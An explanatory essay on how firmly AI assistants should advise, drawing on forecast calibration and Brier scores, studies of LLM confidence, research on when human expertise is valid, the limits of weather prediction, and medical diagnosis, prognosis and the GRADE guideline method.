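# How firmly AI assistants should advise in predictable and unpredictable domains

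## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. People ask them whether to take an umbrella, whether a cough needs a doctor, and whether a government should impose sanctions. These subjects differ greatly in how predictable they are. Meteorologists predict tomorrow's rain well, but few people, if any, can predict the results of a foreign policy fifteen years ahead. An assistant can write about both in the same assured tone, and a reader who knows neither subject has little else to judge the advice by.

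One proposed remedy is a rule that an assistant should advise firmly on subjects where people can predict outcomes well, and hold back where they cannot. Suppose a woman asks on Friday whether to move Saturday's garden party indoors, and the forecast gives a 90% chance of rain. Under the rule, the assistant tells her to move it. If an aide in a foreign ministry asks whether sanctions will make a neighbouring state friendlier fifteen years from now, and whether the minister should back them, the assistant lays out the considerations but doesn't make a recommendation.

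Developers already want something similar. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the damage from a model's errors. The proposal is more specific because it ties how firmly the assistant advises to the subject. Judging it requires some terms from weather forecasting, where people have scored predictions for decades, and some findings from the psychology of expertise.

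### Confidence and firmness

Confidence is the probability a speaker gives, in numbers or words, to a claim being true or an event happening. Firmness is how strongly a speaker urges one course of action over the others. They often go together, as in the garden party case, but not always. If a walker about to cross a moor faces only a 20% chance of a storm, an adviser can still insist on a waterproof jacket, because the jacket weighs little and a soaking far from shelter is dangerous. An adviser may also be 99% sure that each of two trains will arrive before noon and have no reason to urge one over the other. Meteorologists formalise the walker's case with the cost-loss rule, which weighs the burden of protection against the loss it would prevent.

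"Hold back" can therefore mean two things. The assistant might give the aide a modest probability that sanctions will work, or it might decline to say what the minister should do. Each needs its own defence. An adviser who thinks sanctions are about as likely to fail as to work in the long run could still argue firmly against them if the near-term costs are certain and heavy. A hedge is wording, such as "possibly" or "I think", that lowers the confidence of a statement. In this case, it belongs on the prediction, not the recommendation.

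Predictability is how well outcomes in a subject can be forecast from information available beforehand, using the best known method, at a stated time horizon. The horizon matters because rain tomorrow is much easier to predict than rain on a given day two months from now. The definition specifies the best known method so that predictability doesn't depend on the skill of a particular forecaster. An assistant without current weather data will forecast tomorrow's rain badly, however predictable the rain is. Judging a forecaster's skill requires a track record, which is a set of past claims scored against what happened.

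### Scoring a track record

A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that claims given 70% come true 70% of the time. An honest adviser should be calibrated, but calibration is not enough. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, repeats a warning familiar to meteorologists that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative.

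If rain falls on 30 of 100 days in a town, the base rate of rain is 30%. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of similar cases. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a party. Ben forecasts 80% on 30 of the days, and 24 of those are wet. He forecasts about 8.6% on the other 70, and 6 of those are wet. His calibration is also perfect, but his forecasts show which days are more likely to be wet. Forecasters use the term "resolution" for how far a forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently.

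The Brier score is the usual way to combine both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Anna's forecast is off by 0.7 on each of 30 wet days and by 0.3 on each of 70 dry ones, so her score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Ben's score, calculated the same way, is about 0.10.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the N forecasts by the probability stated. Let Pₖ be the probability for group k, nₖ the number of forecasts in the group, fₖ the share of them for which the event occurred, and b the overall base rate. Then:

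Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The reliability term has a misleading name, since the term is a penalty and a calibrated forecaster scores zero on it. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" as a better label. The resolution term is a credit that grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate.

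A third forecaster, Carla, sorts the days exactly as Ben does, but she forecasts 100% on his 30 likely days and 0% on the other 70.

| Forecaster | States | Reliability (penalty) | Resolution (credit) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 80% or 8.6% | 0 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.103 |
| Carla | 100% or 0% | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

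Carla is overconfident but still far more useful than Anna, and her overconfidence is easy to correct. Anyone who has her track record can read her "100%" as 80% and her "0%" as 8.6%, which turns her forecasts into Ben's. Relabelling can't do the same for Anna's forecasts because she gives every day the same number. In a guide to forecast verification, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general principle that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Improving resolution requires information about the individual case.

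A subject's predictability limits how much of that information anyone can have. In the town, the highest possible resolution is 0.21, which would cancel the uncertainty entirely, but a forecaster would have to separate every wet day from every dry one to reach it. Where little can be known in advance, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities have to stay close to the base rate. Part of the proposal therefore follows from calibration alone, because an assistant that states honest probabilities will give few that are far from the base rate on an unpredictable subject, even without a special rule about domains.

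An assistant that stays close to the base rate can still sound sure. Suppose some kind of political upheaval strikes 2% of countries in a year, and nobody can tell which countries are next, so resolution is zero. A calibrated assistant asked about a particular country should still say that an upheaval next year is very unlikely, at 2%. It would earn a Brier score of about 0.02, five times better than Ben's, despite having no skill. The low score comes from the uncertainty term, which, as Zhu and Ebert stress, does not depend on the quality of the forecast. Raw Brier scores are therefore a bad way to rank subjects by predictability. Merkle and Hartman met a further difficulty with mixed sets of questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. A base rate makes sense for rainy days or for months with a war, but not for a mix of questions about elections, share indices and disease counts,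 in which "outcome A" means something different each time.

The skill a record seems to show also depends on the fallback it is compared with. Siegert scored forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, issued one to three months ahead. He used a relative of the Brier score suited to quantities, measured in kelvin. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 when compared with the long-run spread of summers, but 0.043 when compared with a simple rule that starts from the previous summer's temperature. Nearly half of the apparent skill came from a warming trend that the simple rule also picks up.

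### What an average can hide

Calibration is normally an average over everything a forecaster has said, and that average can hide the fault the proposal is meant to fix. An assistant might attach 80% confidence to every answer but be right 95% of the time on one subject and 65% on another. If half its answers are on each subject, it is right 80% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. But readers will trust its answers too little on the first subject and too much on the second. If the assistant instead said 95% on the first and 65% on the second, its Brier score would improve from 0.16 to about 0.14, a gain in resolution that comes only from telling the two subjects apart.

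Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a language model might be systematically underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, yet still be perfectly calibrated overall. They therefore call for multicalibration, which is calibration within each of many groups of cases. The groups may overlap, so one question can count both as mathematics and as high-school level. A group with few scored answers gives only a rough estimate of how often the model is right, and a correction fitted to those answers may make the model's confidence less accurate on new questions.

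*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows the effect in a model called Laya, tested on 1,065 items. The average gap between Laya's confidence and its accuracy is 0.073 when all items are pooled, but 0.143 when the gap is computed separately for each type of item and then averaged. Laya was underconfident by 0.05 on the largest type, with 681 items, and overconfident by 0.22 on another, and these errors partly cancelled when pooled. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses the separate calculation as its main measure because, in a pooled figure, subjects on which a model is nearly perfect would outweigh the harder ones, where readers most need to know how far to trust it.

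In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, preregistered test of eleven well-known assistants on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the direction of the error varied with the type of question. Nearly all of them were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. They did very well on science trivia and on reading passages from the SAT, a US college admission test, but nearly all were underconfident there. An instruction to hedge more on every question would have made their answers to the trivia and reading questions worse.

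In one of the six sets, the true predictability of each question is known. Michael and colleagues gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average, and no model, however intelligent, could do better without more information about the person. On the hardest version, which required a guess within one year, the models put their chance of success at 34.2%, when it was actually 9.6%.

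The models differed widely in how well their stated confidence tracked the difficulty of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 averaged 79.8% confidence but 53.0% success, and its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, as it would if its stated confidence hardly changed. Five models trained to reason at length before answering averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% success. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants. But the questions in this set were all about human lifespan, and the right confidence still ranged from very low to very high, so a label for the subject would not have been enough to set it.

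### When expertise is real

Track records take time to build, and for many kinds of advice nobody has kept one. Psychologists have looked for signs that show in advance whether a person's judgement deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took up this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied the errors of intuitive judgement and Klein the successes of experienced professionals such as fire commanders, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

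Their account treats skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings to mind something learned before. The environment must therefore contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but researchers who questioned them closely found that some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature. A trader trying to predict a share price has no valid cues in public information, because if that information predicted the price, the price would already reflect it.

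Cues can be valid without making outcomes certain. Kahneman and Klein class poker as a high-validity game because a skilled player reliably finds the better bets, even though many of those bets lose. They put long-term political forecasts and the future value of individual stocks at the other extreme, citing Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions for the political forecasts. Practice does not help with such tasks, which Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, compare to calling a fair coin. Someone may have a good run, but there is nothing to learn and the run will not last.

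Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "wicked" when its feedback misleads. He gave the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease, and his track record would have looked excellent. Larrick and Feiler add more ordinary cases, such as managers who see how the people they hired turn out but never learn about the people they rejected.

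Kahneman and Klein conclude that experts cannot tell a sound intuition from a worthless one by how it feels. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and was convinced that he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his conviction persisted. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that confidence tends to depend on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality. Thin but repetitive evidence makes a coherent story, so people hold the resulting judgement too strongly and present it too assertively. The two therefore argue that it is safer to ignore how sure the judge feels and to ask about the environment and the judge's history of learning it.

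That advice is the best support the proposal has in the older literature, but it only partly applies to AI. The condition about the environment applies to any forecaster, since no program can use cues that do not exist. A cue can be valid, however, even if humans cannot use it. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between professional judgement and simple statistical rules, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 and the professionals in 8, largely because rules apply weak cues more consistently than people do. A machine may therefore find some predictability in a subject where human experts do poorly. The condition about learning is harder to apply to AI, because a language model learns from text, much of which records what people believed and how confidently they said it, and only some of which records how things turned out. Another limit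 is that Kahneman and Klein discuss how far to trust a judgement, not how strongly an adviser should urge an action once the odds are known.

The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier sorted professions by whether their experienced members perform well. His *Competence in experts* (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. The professions that performed well, as Kahneman and Klein report them, were livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Those that did not were stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Good performance was associated with predictable outcomes, ample experience, good feedback, and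 subjects that do not change while being examined, such as soil samples as opposed to job applicants.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, so an assistant can't always decide how firmly to advise from the profession alone. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they believe it is the rule. Auditors, for example, judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud less well, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. In *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010), Shanteau and Dalgleish later argued that one should assess experts on the specific tasks of their field, not by general characteristics.

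Fractionated expertise is also a source of overconfidence. An intelligence analyst may get ample feedback on short-term judgements about a conflict and be rightly confident in them. Failures of long-term judgement become apparent late, rarely and ambiguously, so the analyst's confidence spreads to questions where they have no skill. Larrick and Feiler describe a case in which the two kinds of question are almost identical. A financial analyst can say what a company's stock ought to be worth, because earnings and the market's usual price-to-earnings ratio determine most of it, and analysts tend to agree. Whether the price will rise from there is close to unpredictable. A customer may ask an assistant both questions together, and a rule that sets one degree of confidence for all of "finance" will be wrong for at least one of them.

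## Weather: a domain with a strong record

If an assistant should be firm about any prediction, tomorrow's weather is a good candidate. Forecasters make numerical predictions every day and learn within a day or two whether they were right. They therefore have the two conditions that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill: a predictable environment and a chance to learn it. They have also scored their forecasts for over a century, so anyone can check how accurate they are and how far ahead their skill extends.

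### How forecasters became well calibrated

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every forecast should carry a number showing how likely the forecaster thought it was to come true. He had tried this on 1,951 predictions. Those he rated "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those he gave "normal probability" 93.8% of the time, and those he called "doubtful" 78.7% of the time. Many listeners would take "doubtful" to mean less likely than not, so the word alone would have misled them. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) recounts Cooke's results in a review of how well people's stated probabilities match events.

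The US weather service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler describe in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973). The service later checked forecasts from across the country for April 1967 to March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues show a quarter of the data, with more than 16,800 forecasts at each of three lead times. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the first period ahead and 5 points for the third.

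Forecasters did less well in Murphy and Winkler's own experiments. Forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and in Seattle stated the chance of rain for the following day, both before and after seeing a computer system's prediction. Across all 7,188 forecasts, it rained less often than they said it would. Forecasters in Salt Lake City had shown the same bias in 1951. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this bias arises because people seldom complain about carrying an umbrella on a dry day but do complain when a forecast leaves them without one in the rain. Murphy thought the national figures were a better guide to forecasters' performance, because they came from daily work and from people with more practice at stating probabilities.

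Practice with one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes an experiment in Denver from August 1972 to March 1973 in which four experienced forecasters predicted daily high and low temperatures. Two gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the temperature. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained it 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. The other two had to use ranges 5°F and 9°F wide and state the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Their probabilities were consistently too high. All four worked in the same office and knew the local weather but were not used to giving probabilities for temperature.

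Even so, the first two did far better than most people do at such tasks. In studies outside meteorology, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside those ranges 20 to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

Lichtenstein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that daily practice explained the forecasters' advantage, but they wanted more research. They describe a 1958 experiment on feedback in which fourteen people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and said how confident they were. After each of five sessions, they saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. By the fifth session, the gap between the two had shrunk by 48% on average. Among six others who never saw that comparison, it grew by 36%. The task was artificial and the groups were small, but the result supports the idea that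 feedback improves calibration.

Feedback is only useful if everyone agrees on what counts as a correct forecast. In the US programme, "rain" means at least 0.01 inch at a given point, usually the official rain gauge. The calibration of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, changed substantially when researchers counted smaller traces as rain. Murphy and Winkler also asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and anywhere in the area. Rain at one gauge is rain in the area, so the chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any gauge, but on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave a lower figure for the area. An assistant that passes on "a 40% chance of rain" should therefore make clear where and when that applies.

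*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that US rain forecasts were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution.

### Why skill falls with lead time

A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere. This estimate always contains errors because instruments are imprecise and don't cover every place, and the errors grow as the forecast runs. Weather services therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If it rains in nearly all of them, the forecaster can be confident of rain. At longer lead times, the forecasts diverge until they differ as much as randomly chosen days in the same season. The best available probability is then the base rate for that season.

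How errors grow determines whether better instruments could extend the range of useful forecasts indefinitely. Suppose errors double every five days, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches eight times today's starting error. The forecast lasts for three doublings, or 15 days. Each halving of the starting error would add five days, without limit.

The butterfly effect, in the sense meteorologists now use, limits those gains. Very small errors grow faster than large ones because they begin in small, short-lived features, such as gusts and individual clouds, and then spread to larger ones. The first halving of the starting error might add five days, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. If that pattern continued, the total gain would never exceed ten days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect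 in conventional models, which calculate the weather from physical equations. The smallest starting errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so reducing them further brought little benefit.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled in five days, and extrapolating from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks. Later estimates are somewhat longer. One study found that cutting the starting errors of current forecasts to a tenth would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations with almost perfect starting conditions, errors levelled off after about 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

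These limits apply to large weather patterns. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) explains that the two-week figure traditionally refers to forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. A map of that height shows the large ridges and troughs that steer the weather. A forecaster who can place a trough correctly nine days ahead may be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular garden that afternoon.

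### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. A model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts its state usually 6 to 24 hours later, and then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, these models outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body whose forecasts many countries use, now runs one, called AIFS Single, in its regular service. In its annual report for 2025, the centre describes it as up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient.

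Physics-based forecasting has improved too. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that a November 2024 upgrade to the centre's main system raised its scores outside the tropics by several percent for forecasts some days ahead. No single upgrade since 2011 had brought a larger gain in the ensemble's forecasts of conditions above the surface. Because a gain of several percent is the best in over a decade, the range of useful forecasts is probably growing slowly.

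The best AI models have not passed the two-week limit in ordinary use. Forecasters often treat a forecast as useful while its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate at 0.6 or higher with the actual ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that, by that standard, the AI model Pangu-Weather was useful for 9.3 days when it predicted in 24-hour steps, but a version that used one-hour steps was useful for only 2.0 days.

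This is surprising because finer steps normally make a physical simulation more accurate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the AI models they tested lacked the butterfly effect when trained on the usual coarse data, which have long time steps and little fine detail. They attribute both findings to the absence from such data of the small, fast features in which errors grow most quickly. A model can still learn the average effect of those features on the large pattern, so it predicts the pattern well without the rapid growth of errors. In the one-hour version, error growth was closer to realistic, but the forecasts were worse.

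A one-hour model also has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives the model's own errors more chances to build up. But in a simplified mathematical system where the researchers controlled the training data, errors generally still grew slowly, even at the shortest time step, in models given only the large-scale variables. The number of steps is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, another AI model. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the estimated state of the atmosphere at each one until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced ten-day errors by 86% on average. For 61 of the cases, they used more precise calculations and a longer period to match. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and still had some skill at 33 days.

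Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, since the adjustments depended on knowing the weather that followed. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%. Also, if small errors don't grow rapidly in AI models of this kind, a long forecast from one can't show that they don't grow rapidly in the real atmosphere. The experiment does show that a model can follow the large-scale weather of a real month from a suitable starting point. Nobody yet knows whether that starting point can be found in advance, so for now an assistant asked about rain on a particular day two months away should give little more than the base rate.

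### Weak spots in a strong domain

Even a day ahead, forecasters predict some kinds of weather better than others. Kahneman and Klein contrast hail with temperature and routine rain. Hail comes from individual thunderstorms and may strike one village and miss the next, and it depends on the small, fast features that are hardest to predict. Hail is also rare at any one place, so a local forecaster gets far less feedback on hail forecasts than on rain forecasts.

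Hurricane forecasts are similarly uneven, even for a single storm. According to *New Publication*, a summary by the research institute CIRA of the US National Hurricane Center's verification report, the centre's forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go in 2025 were more accurate than its 2020–2024 average at every lead time. Its forecasts of how strong they would become did less well in a difficult season with three hurricanes of the highest category. If a resident asks whether a storm will arrive and how bad it will be, an assistant should answer the first question with more confidence than the second.

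AI models have their own weakness with extremes that have no precedent in their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list this as a known failure, although they note that a model can sometimes learn from similar events in other regions. Average scores do little to reveal the problem, because record-breaking weather makes up a very small share of the days in any test. ECMWF's own verification report deals largely with the large-scale flow of the atmosphere, so a good headline score is weak evidence that a model can forecast a freak storm over one town. Such a storm can cause enormous losses, however, so even a small probability of one may be reason enough to act.

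### From a forecast to firm advice

The cost-loss rule makes this exact. Suppose protection costs C, and going without it means a loss of L if the bad weather comes. Let p be the probability of bad weather. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't protect loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is an average loss of p × L. Protection is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

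Protect when p > C/L

| Chance of rain | Cost of protection | Loss prevented | Threshold (C/L) | Average loss without protection | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 100 | 10% | 30 | Protect |
| 60% | 70 | 100 | 70% | 60 | Don't protect |

In the first case rain is unlikely, but the advice to protect is firm. Protecting saves 20 on average, and the advice would be wrong only if the true chance of rain were below 10%. In the second case rain is more likely than not, but the right advice is to do nothing. That advice is a little less secure, because it would be wrong if the true chance were above 70%. Both recommendations would still be right if the forecasts were off by 3 to 5 percentage points, the average error in the national figures from the 1960s. Firm advice can therefore rest on a forecast that is far from certain.

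The rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If protection saved only 80 of the 100 in the first case, the threshold would rise to 10/80, or 12.5%. The rule also treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Someone who would be ruined by the larger loss may sensibly take protection at a lower probability, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

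The cost-loss rule also shows why forecasters shouldn't overstate the chance of rain to keep people from getting wet. Suppose the true chance is 60% and a cautious forecaster says 75%. The person in the second case now protects, paying 70 to avoid an average loss of 60. A forecaster can't know every listener's costs, so the safest course is to give the honest probability and let listeners set their own thresholds based on their costs. An assistant that knows the user's costs can also recommend whether to protect, provided it keeps that recommendation separate from its estimate of the probability.

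How much a better forecast helps also depends on that threshold. Anna forecasts 30% every day, while Ben forecasts either 80% or 8.6%. The table shows the average daily cost to people who act on each forecaster's probabilities, if they lose 100 whenever it rains and they are unprotected.

| Cost of protection | Following Anna | Following Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 70 | 30 | 27 |

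Ben's skill halves the cost for the person who pays 30 for protection, because Anna's forecast puts that person exactly at the threshold. It makes much less difference to the other two. When protection costs 10, the base rate of 30% is well above the threshold, so an adviser with no forecast could firmly recommend protecting every day.

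## Medicine: strong in some tasks, weak in others

Doctors have a more varied job than weather forecasters. They diagnose symptoms, estimate how long patients will live and predict whether treatments will help, and their success varies widely across these tasks. Medicine is therefore a clear case of fractionated expertise.

### Diagnosis

In an online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States each diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the information in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and the definitive test results. At each stage, the doctors named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

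If a rating of 7.2 means roughly 72%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. The ratings were not probabilities, so these gaps are approximate, but a 0.8-point drop in confidence is clearly too small for such a large fall in accuracy. Overconfidence could also affect care, because more confident doctors requested fewer additional tests. The doctors asked for more reference material on the harder cases, so they may have noticed the difficulty even though their ratings hardly changed.

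Such hard cases make up less than half of everyday practice, and doctors do much better on other sets of cases. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, 248 physicians, nine in ten of them fully qualified family doctors, gave the expected diagnosis in 79% of their answers. A patient therefore can't tell how far to trust a diagnosis just from knowing that a doctor made it.

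A doctor's confidence is also a weak guide to accuracy. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* compared the average confidence of trainees in internal medicine with their average accuracy. Differences in confidence accounted for only 3% of the differences in accuracy, so a patient who chose the more confident of two trainees would have gained almost nothing. The trainees judged the cases they got right to be less complex than the ones they got wrong, so their sense of a case's difficulty was some guide to whether they were right, but they made little use of it. They wanted to consult further resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

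### Prognosis

Doctors have a poor record of estimating how long dying patients will live. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, followed people who entered five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago in 1996. They telephoned each patient's referring doctor at admission for an estimate of survival and later compared it with the date of death. In all, 343 doctors gave estimates for 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days.

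Christakis and Lamont counted a doctor's estimate as accurate if the patient's actual survival was within a third of it. They found that 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Even when they accepted any survival between half and twice the estimate, only 34% were accurate. The doctors gave their estimates to researchers, not patients, so they had no need to soften the news.

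Predicted survival was on average 5.3 times actual survival. Patients who died within days raised that average considerably, because even a short estimate was many times too long for them. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports less extreme medians of 77 days predicted and 24 days actual.

The longer a doctor had known a patient, the more likely the doctor's estimate was to be wrong. The most experienced quarter of doctors did better than the rest. Christakis and Lamont suggest getting a second opinion from an experienced doctor who is less personally invested in the patient.

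A reader could correct for doctors' optimism by shortening every estimate, as with Carla's overconfident rain forecasts, but the corrected estimates would still do a poor job of separating patients with days to live from patients with months. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was only 0.28. The bias also varies between settings. Across the 17 studies that the systematic review compared, with 4,511 estimates, median predicted survival ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long, so a correction fitted in one hospital could make estimates worse in another.

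However, doctors can be well calibrated about survival. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, asked oncologists about 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer. For each patient, the oncologists estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live, which gave a worst case, a middle estimate and a best case. These estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than their worst-case estimate, which is the share it implied.

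The patients in that study had a median survival of 12 months, so they were at an earlier stage than the hospice patients. The form of the question may therefore explain only part of the difference. Specialist training is unlikely to explain much of it, because only 23% of the oncologists' estimates in the Chicago study were accurate. An assistant asked "How long do I have?" could follow Stockler and colleagues' method and describe a range for similar patients. It could state that range confidently without claiming to predict where in it the patient will fall.

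### Treatment effects

Researchers can test in trials whether a treatment works, but they have tested some treatments much more thoroughly than others. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) examined guidelines from the main US societies for cardiology and clinical oncology and counted what share of the recommendations rest on each quality of evidence.

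| Guidelines | Recommendations | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 1,434 | 7% | 58% | 35% |
| Oncology | 1,094 | 24% | 39% | 37% |

Both specialties include some treatments whose effects are well known and others whose effects are very uncertain, so an assistant would learn little about how sure to be even from a label as narrow as "cardiology".

Even good evidence about a treatment may not allow a good forecast for an individual patient. Suppose trials show that a drug lowers the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 10% to 7%. A guideline panel could be almost certain of both figures, but only about 3 in 100 patients who take the drug avoid a heart attack because of it, and nobody can say in advance which ones. Intelligence analysts similarly distinguish how likely an event is from how well supported that estimate is. An assistant should tell the patient both how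 strong the evidence is and how likely the drug is to help them, since "the evidence is strong" can easily sound like "this will work for you".

### How guideline panels separate certainty from strength

Many panels turn such evidence into advice with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes the process. In one of its examples, patients who have had a first blood clot in a deep vein with no obvious cause must decide, after some months on the anticoagulant warfarin, whether to keep taking it.

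The panel first specifies which patients, options and outcomes the question covers. Here the outcomes include another clot, serious bleeding and the inconvenience of treatment. The panel rates the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9 and treats those rated 7 or above as critical. It then gathers the relevant studies and estimates how each option affects each outcome.

Next, the panel rates its certainty in each estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high and evidence from observational studies starts as low. Five problems can lower the rating:

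- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- results that conflict between studies
- evidence from patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- estimates too imprecise to settle the matter
- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

Three findings can raise it. The effect may be very large, or it may grow with the dose. Or any bias left in the studies would probably have made the effect look smaller, so the true effect is likely to be at least as large as the one observed.

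The overall rating of the evidence is normally the rating for the critical outcome with the least certain evidence. A panel can disregard that outcome if it would not change the decision. For example, good evidence that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes may be enough to recommend them to people at high risk, even if their effect on coronary deaths is less certain.

The panel then decides what to recommend and how strongly. A strong recommendation means that most people in the patient's situation would want the treatment and only a small proportion would not. A weak, or conditional, recommendation means that most would want it but many would not. Large benefits, small harms and high certainty favour a strong recommendation. High costs and large differences in what patients value count against one.

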